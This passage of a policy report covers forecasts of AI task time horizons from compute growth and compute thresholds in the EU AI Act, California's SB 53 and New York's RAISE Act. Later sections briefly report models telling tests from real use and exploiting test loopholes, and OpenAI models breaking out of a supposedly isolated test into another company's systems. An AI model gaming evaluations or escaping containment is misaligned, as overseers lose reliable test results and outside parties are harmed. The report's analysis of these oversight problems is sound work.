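where a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. The growth rates here are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate for λ/β of about 0.95. Together, these imply that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.89. If compute grew 4× a year, the time horizon would grow about 3.4× a year, close to METR's original trend of a doubling every seven months. If compute grew 2× a year, the time horizon would double about every 14 months.

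The model assumes that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, while research labor does not. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which automated researchers improve AI ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Leaving out human labor matters less. With human labor included, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had been trained. The largest models fell slightly below the line. They do not consider this test decisive.

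The forecast combines a reconstruction of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 with the company's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by the news site *The Information*. Compute grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extrapolation suggests. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because models would reach that milestone later even without a slowdown, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slower period.

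The slight bend in the data may indicate that larger models gain less from extra compute. If so, the delays grow, and the one-week milestone at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

Progress has already outpaced this forecast. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in November 2025, one doubling every seven months would have led to one-week tasks around September 2027. METR's new tests put the best models at about a working week by November 2026. For the formula to produce the recent growth of about 10× a year, compute would have to grow about 13× a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew about 4× a year through 2025.

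This is a good reason to distrust the dates of 2029 and 2033, since both depend on the slower trend. It does not show that compute no longer matters. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which the forecasting model leaves out, and their introduction may have caused a temporary burst of progress.

### Forecasts of faster progress and a survey of experts

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), says that long-range forecasts depend mainly on the doubling time. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month of work. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach it in half that time, around the spring of 2027.

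The study forecast that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, and that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The newest models have reached that range, and METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is some evidence that the effect has begun.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats such feedback as central. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its researchers Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the current doubling time is 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, task length would grow from one working week in November 2026 to one month by the summer of 2027, about six years before Whitfill and colleagues' date.

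The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is far more cautious, though about a more demanding milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, give a median of 2047.

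A model could complete month-long programming tasks in 2027 and still fail this test for many years, so the two forecasts do not directly contradict each other. The institute has also noted that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. The survey is therefore better evidence of how much specialists disagree with the fastest forecasts than of the date.

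### Data that would separate the forecasts

A period of slower compute growth would be the most informative test. If OpenAI's research compute grows only 2× a year after 2028, Whitfill and colleagues' formula predicts that time horizons will double about every 14 months. If horizons instead kept doubling every four months through two or three such years, algorithms would have to be improving without a matching increase in experiments, which would favor the forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration. For a fair comparison, METR would need to limit the compute each model uses to answer and include work that a computer cannot grade.

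Evidence about compute itself should come sooner. The spare-capacity argument is correct if frontier developers' share of the world's AI chips stops rising while their compute growth falls from 4× a year toward the industry's rate. It is too pessimistic if their share keeps rising and total capital spending also starts to double each year. Developers could settle how long training runs last by publishing the training time of each model, which few now do for their largest systems.

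Factory construction is the earliest sign of whether the industry expects to sustain its present growth. A new chip factory takes four to five years, so any that will add to supply in 2031 must be under way by 2026 or 2027. Orders for chip-packaging equipment, high-bandwidth memory and power plants would also show this years in advance.

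## How AI rules use compute forecasts

Several governments decide which AI models need closer oversight based on how much compute was used to train them. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. These thresholds are fixed until officials change them, while the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year. A threshold that covered only the largest models when lawmakers chose it can cover dozens of models a few years later.

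### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it begins, but needs a model before it can test for dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act relies on this difference. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, companies plan training far ahead and reserve computing power for it, so they can know in advance that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold.

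Training compute also loosely tracks a model's ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) says a model's performance corresponds to its training compute "with occasional surprising leaps". Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls training compute one of the relevant approximations for capability at the time the Act took effect.

A compute threshold also exempts most small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At 40% utilization and the H100 rental prices quoted earlier ($2 to $4 an hour), a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $14 million to $28 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much.

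### What follows from crossing each line

| Law | Line | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51, 52 and 55 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, risk assessment, adversarial testing, cybersecurity, incident reports |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
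| New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, in force from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework |
| US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training activities, security and safety tests |

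None of these laws forbids a company to train or release a model merely because it crosses the line.

The EU also sets a lower compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as "general-purpose" if it was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, can generate language or turn text into images or video, and can competently do a wide range of tasks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers of such models have to document them and comply with copyright law.

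The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must then assess the model's risks, deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* summarizes.

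The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before the model exists. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, it runs from the moment the model meets the compute threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". A steady 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the threshold on day 20, but a company that planned the run in advance would already have known that it would. With its notice, the company can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model goes on a public list.

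The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

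California's definition, in section 22757.11 of its Business and Professions Code, counts the computing power used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The final version of New York's law moved close to California's. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in 2025, based its main condition on the cost of training rather than the company's revenue.

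President Biden's 2023 order also covered data centers that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, about the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has about 15 times that capacity. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### How quickly a fixed line ages

Suppose a government decides that 10²⁵ FLOP is too low and raises its line tenfold. If the largest training runs grow 5× a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, they make up the difference in

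ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years,

or about 17 months. A hundredfold increase would last less than three years.

When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 then set a record of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the threshold. Restoring the original ratio would mean raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the number that California and New York chose. If there have been larger undisclosed runs, it would have to be higher.

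Hardware has changed even more. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under five hours and 10²⁶ in about two days.

### Forecasts and counts of covered models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They started with the world's total compute for AI and assumed it would grow by a median of about 4.1× a year, a weighted average of two conflicting estimates. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of that compute to training released models, and for 2027 and 2028, 30%.

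Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of it. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of the total. They drew models at random from each size group until they had used up that group's compute, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

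| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models added each year above 10²⁵ FLOP rises from 32 in 2026 to 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total still grows more slowly than an exponential, because its yearly growth factor falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

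Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got similar results. It projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and training time, then estimated how many other models would come close to that size. It forecast around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a pessimistic scenario and 80 in an optimistic one. By 2030 it forecast 235 models, with 61 in the pessimistic scenario and 528 in the optimistic one. Most of this uncertainty comes from how much companies will invest and how many will compete near the frontier.

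Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. They had used data from the same years to build their forecasting model, which weakens this evidence. For 2024, which they had not used to build it, they estimated 23 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the actual count was 24. But they had set the size of that year's largest AI model to its known value.

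The best public count is also out of date. In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. The count had therefore reached the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast interval for the end of 2025, which is 32 models, about half a year early. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

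Far fewer models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Epoch AI estimates that four had done so by July 2025: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Such counts are uncertain. Epoch AI has two conflicting estimates for GPT-4.5, one above the threshold and one below it. OpenAI knows the true figure, but outsiders can't check whether it exceeds the threshold.

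The number of models exaggerates how many companies a regulator has to supervise. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. But the count could also miss some companies, because Epoch AI doesn't count variants of the same model separately, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own. Kumar and Manning caution that EU law may not cover some models on such lists, such as those released only in China or those that only make video.

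### Where compute and risk come apart

As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach a given level of ability. By the common estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so at that rate, matching it would have taken only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by November 2026. A model as capable as those EU lawmakers would have wanted to examine in 2023 could now be well below their compute threshold.

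This creates a conflict over which way to move the threshold. A threshold meant to catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm has to fall by a factor of about three each year as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise by a factor of about five each year to keep up with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler (2024) acknowledge in *Training Compute Thresholds* that efficiency gains may gradually weaken the relationship between a particular threshold and the risk it stands for.

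Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which implies that the threshold should rise as models improve. A model as good as GPT-4 no longer qualifies. But if GPT-4's abilities were dangerous in 2023, newer models don't make them harmless. Raising the threshold makes sense only if society has become better at resisting the harm, or if the original threshold was too cautious.

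Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output, causes a different problem, because the small model gains much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, although it set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2024. Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, has never been near the frontier, but it took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and so is above the 10²⁵ threshold, while the more capable o1-mini is probably below it.

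EU lawmakers anticipated part of this, since Recital 111 also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the parts they keep. The concern about precision is reasonable, but it is a poor argument for leaving this compute out entirely, because a rough estimate would be enough for a model far above or below the threshold.

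The EU's threshold counts compute used to fine-tune a model before release, but not compute used after release, such as for running the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power for each answer. Two companies could each train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one could then give its model 1,000 times as much computation for each hard problem. That model might be able to do much more, but both would stay below the threshold.

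### A first filter, and the alternatives

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. The EU's AI Office similarly called it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in a working document quoted by Out-Law News. Kumar and Manning repeat the defence that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. Regulators can use it to choose which models to examine, then determine which of those are dangerous.

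This deals well with harmless models above the compute threshold, because their developers can contest the classification, but less well with dangerous models below it. The Commission can designate those too, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and can consider the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. But somebody has to notice the model first, so how well the filter works depends on how well models below the threshold are monitored.

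**Updating the threshold** is the simplest remedy. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which doesn't require a new law. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would put both of the French company Mistral's models on Epoch AI's list below the threshold, since they took 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and the legal text of 27 July 2026 kept the old threshold.

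Setting the compute threshold relative to the largest model would keep the number of models it covers stable. Kumar and Manning forecast that in each year from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 new models would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model, although their 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. A regulator could reset the threshold every three months.

The drawback is that one company's training run would change other developers' duties. With Grok 4 as the largest model, a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would apply above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a competitor then trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and the rule would no longer cover GPT-4.5, even though it had become no safer. The regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest run used, which developers often keep secret.

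Testing a model's capabilities directly would address the risk itself, and the EU already allows for it. But a complete test has to wait until after training, and the results can be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers would also have less reason to look hard for a bad result if it brought new duties.

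California and New York use revenue alongside compute because it is easy to verify and changes slowly. A revenue threshold also limits the heaviest duties to companies that can afford them. Used alone, it would miss a well-funded laboratory that had trained a very capable model but had nothing to sell yet.

### Rules for steady growth, faster growth and jumps

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Each of these outcomes calls for a different rule. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

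If computing power grows steadily, scheduled reviews are enough as long as they are frequent. The next table shows how much the largest training run would grow between reviews.

| Growth in training compute | Time to grow tenfold | Growth between yearly reviews | Growth between three-yearly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× a year (Moore's law) | 6.7 years | 1.4× | 2.8× |
| 3.6× a year (if run length stops growing) | 22 months | 3.6× | 47× |
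| 5× a year (trend since 2020) | 17 months | 5× | 125× |
| 10× a year | 12 months | 10× | 1,000× |

A threshold reviewed every three years would stay nearly current if compute grew at the pace of Moore's law. With growth of 5× a year, the same schedule leaves the threshold two orders of magnitude behind. California's law requires the state's technology department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them. The EU can act faster but has no fixed schedule.

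A rise in the growth rate would make any schedule based on the old rate too slow. An automatic formula would help if faster growth came from larger training runs, since the threshold would follow the measured record. It wouldn't help with a change like the acceleration of 2024, when capability began to rise about twice as fast while training compute stayed on its trend. To notice that kind of change, regulators need to track test results and companies' total compute as well as the size of individual runs.

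A sudden jump leaves no time for a review. A fixed threshold can still help if the jump comes from an unusually large training run, because the developer has to give notice beforehand. If it comes from a better algorithm, only a capability trigger would catch it. Such a trigger is an "if-then" rule, written in advance, that requires certain safeguards before anyone uses a model that can do a specified dangerous thing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary.

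In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The order named the models and used no compute threshold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) links the order to reports that a preview model had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

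The government acted within days, which a yearly review could not have done. But it had to improvise the scope of its action, which hurt its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access in advance and maintain basic computer security. Basic security is worthwhile whether AI progress jumps, speeds up or slows down, because most successful intrusions still exploit familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software.

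They also argue that regulators pay too much attention to public release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test that OpenAI believed was isolated. A duty that begins when a product goes on sale would have come too late. The EU requires notice earlier, before or during training, but notice alone wouldn't have made the test secure.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

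Thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, but they don't limit how fast developers can scale up. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for limits on that speed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Coordination across the industry would need an antitrust waiver, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may be acting as a cartel.

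Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already put much of what Amodei proposes into law in August 2025. His proposals overlap with the AI Act on evaluation and reporting, but the Act does not limit the pace of AI development, so coordination on pace would be new.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Others objected. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

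A limit on training compute would slow progress by less than it seems. Suppose developers agreed to let their largest runs grow only 2× a year instead of 5×, while algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3× a year. The product of compute and efficiency would grow 6× a year instead of 15×. On a logarithmic scale, growth would slow by about a third. The effect would be larger if the agreement also covered the experiments developers need to find better algorithms, but experiments are much harder for an outsider to count than one large training run.

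Competition is the more serious difficulty, because others could catch up if only the leading American companies slowed down. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to let anyone download it. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A pause by the leading companies would narrow that gap, but the danger would remain.

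An agreement between the United States and China could reduce this problem, because the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Each government would need a way to verify the other's training runs. The agreement would not cover models that people have already downloaded, and better algorithms would keep reducing the hardware needed to match those models.
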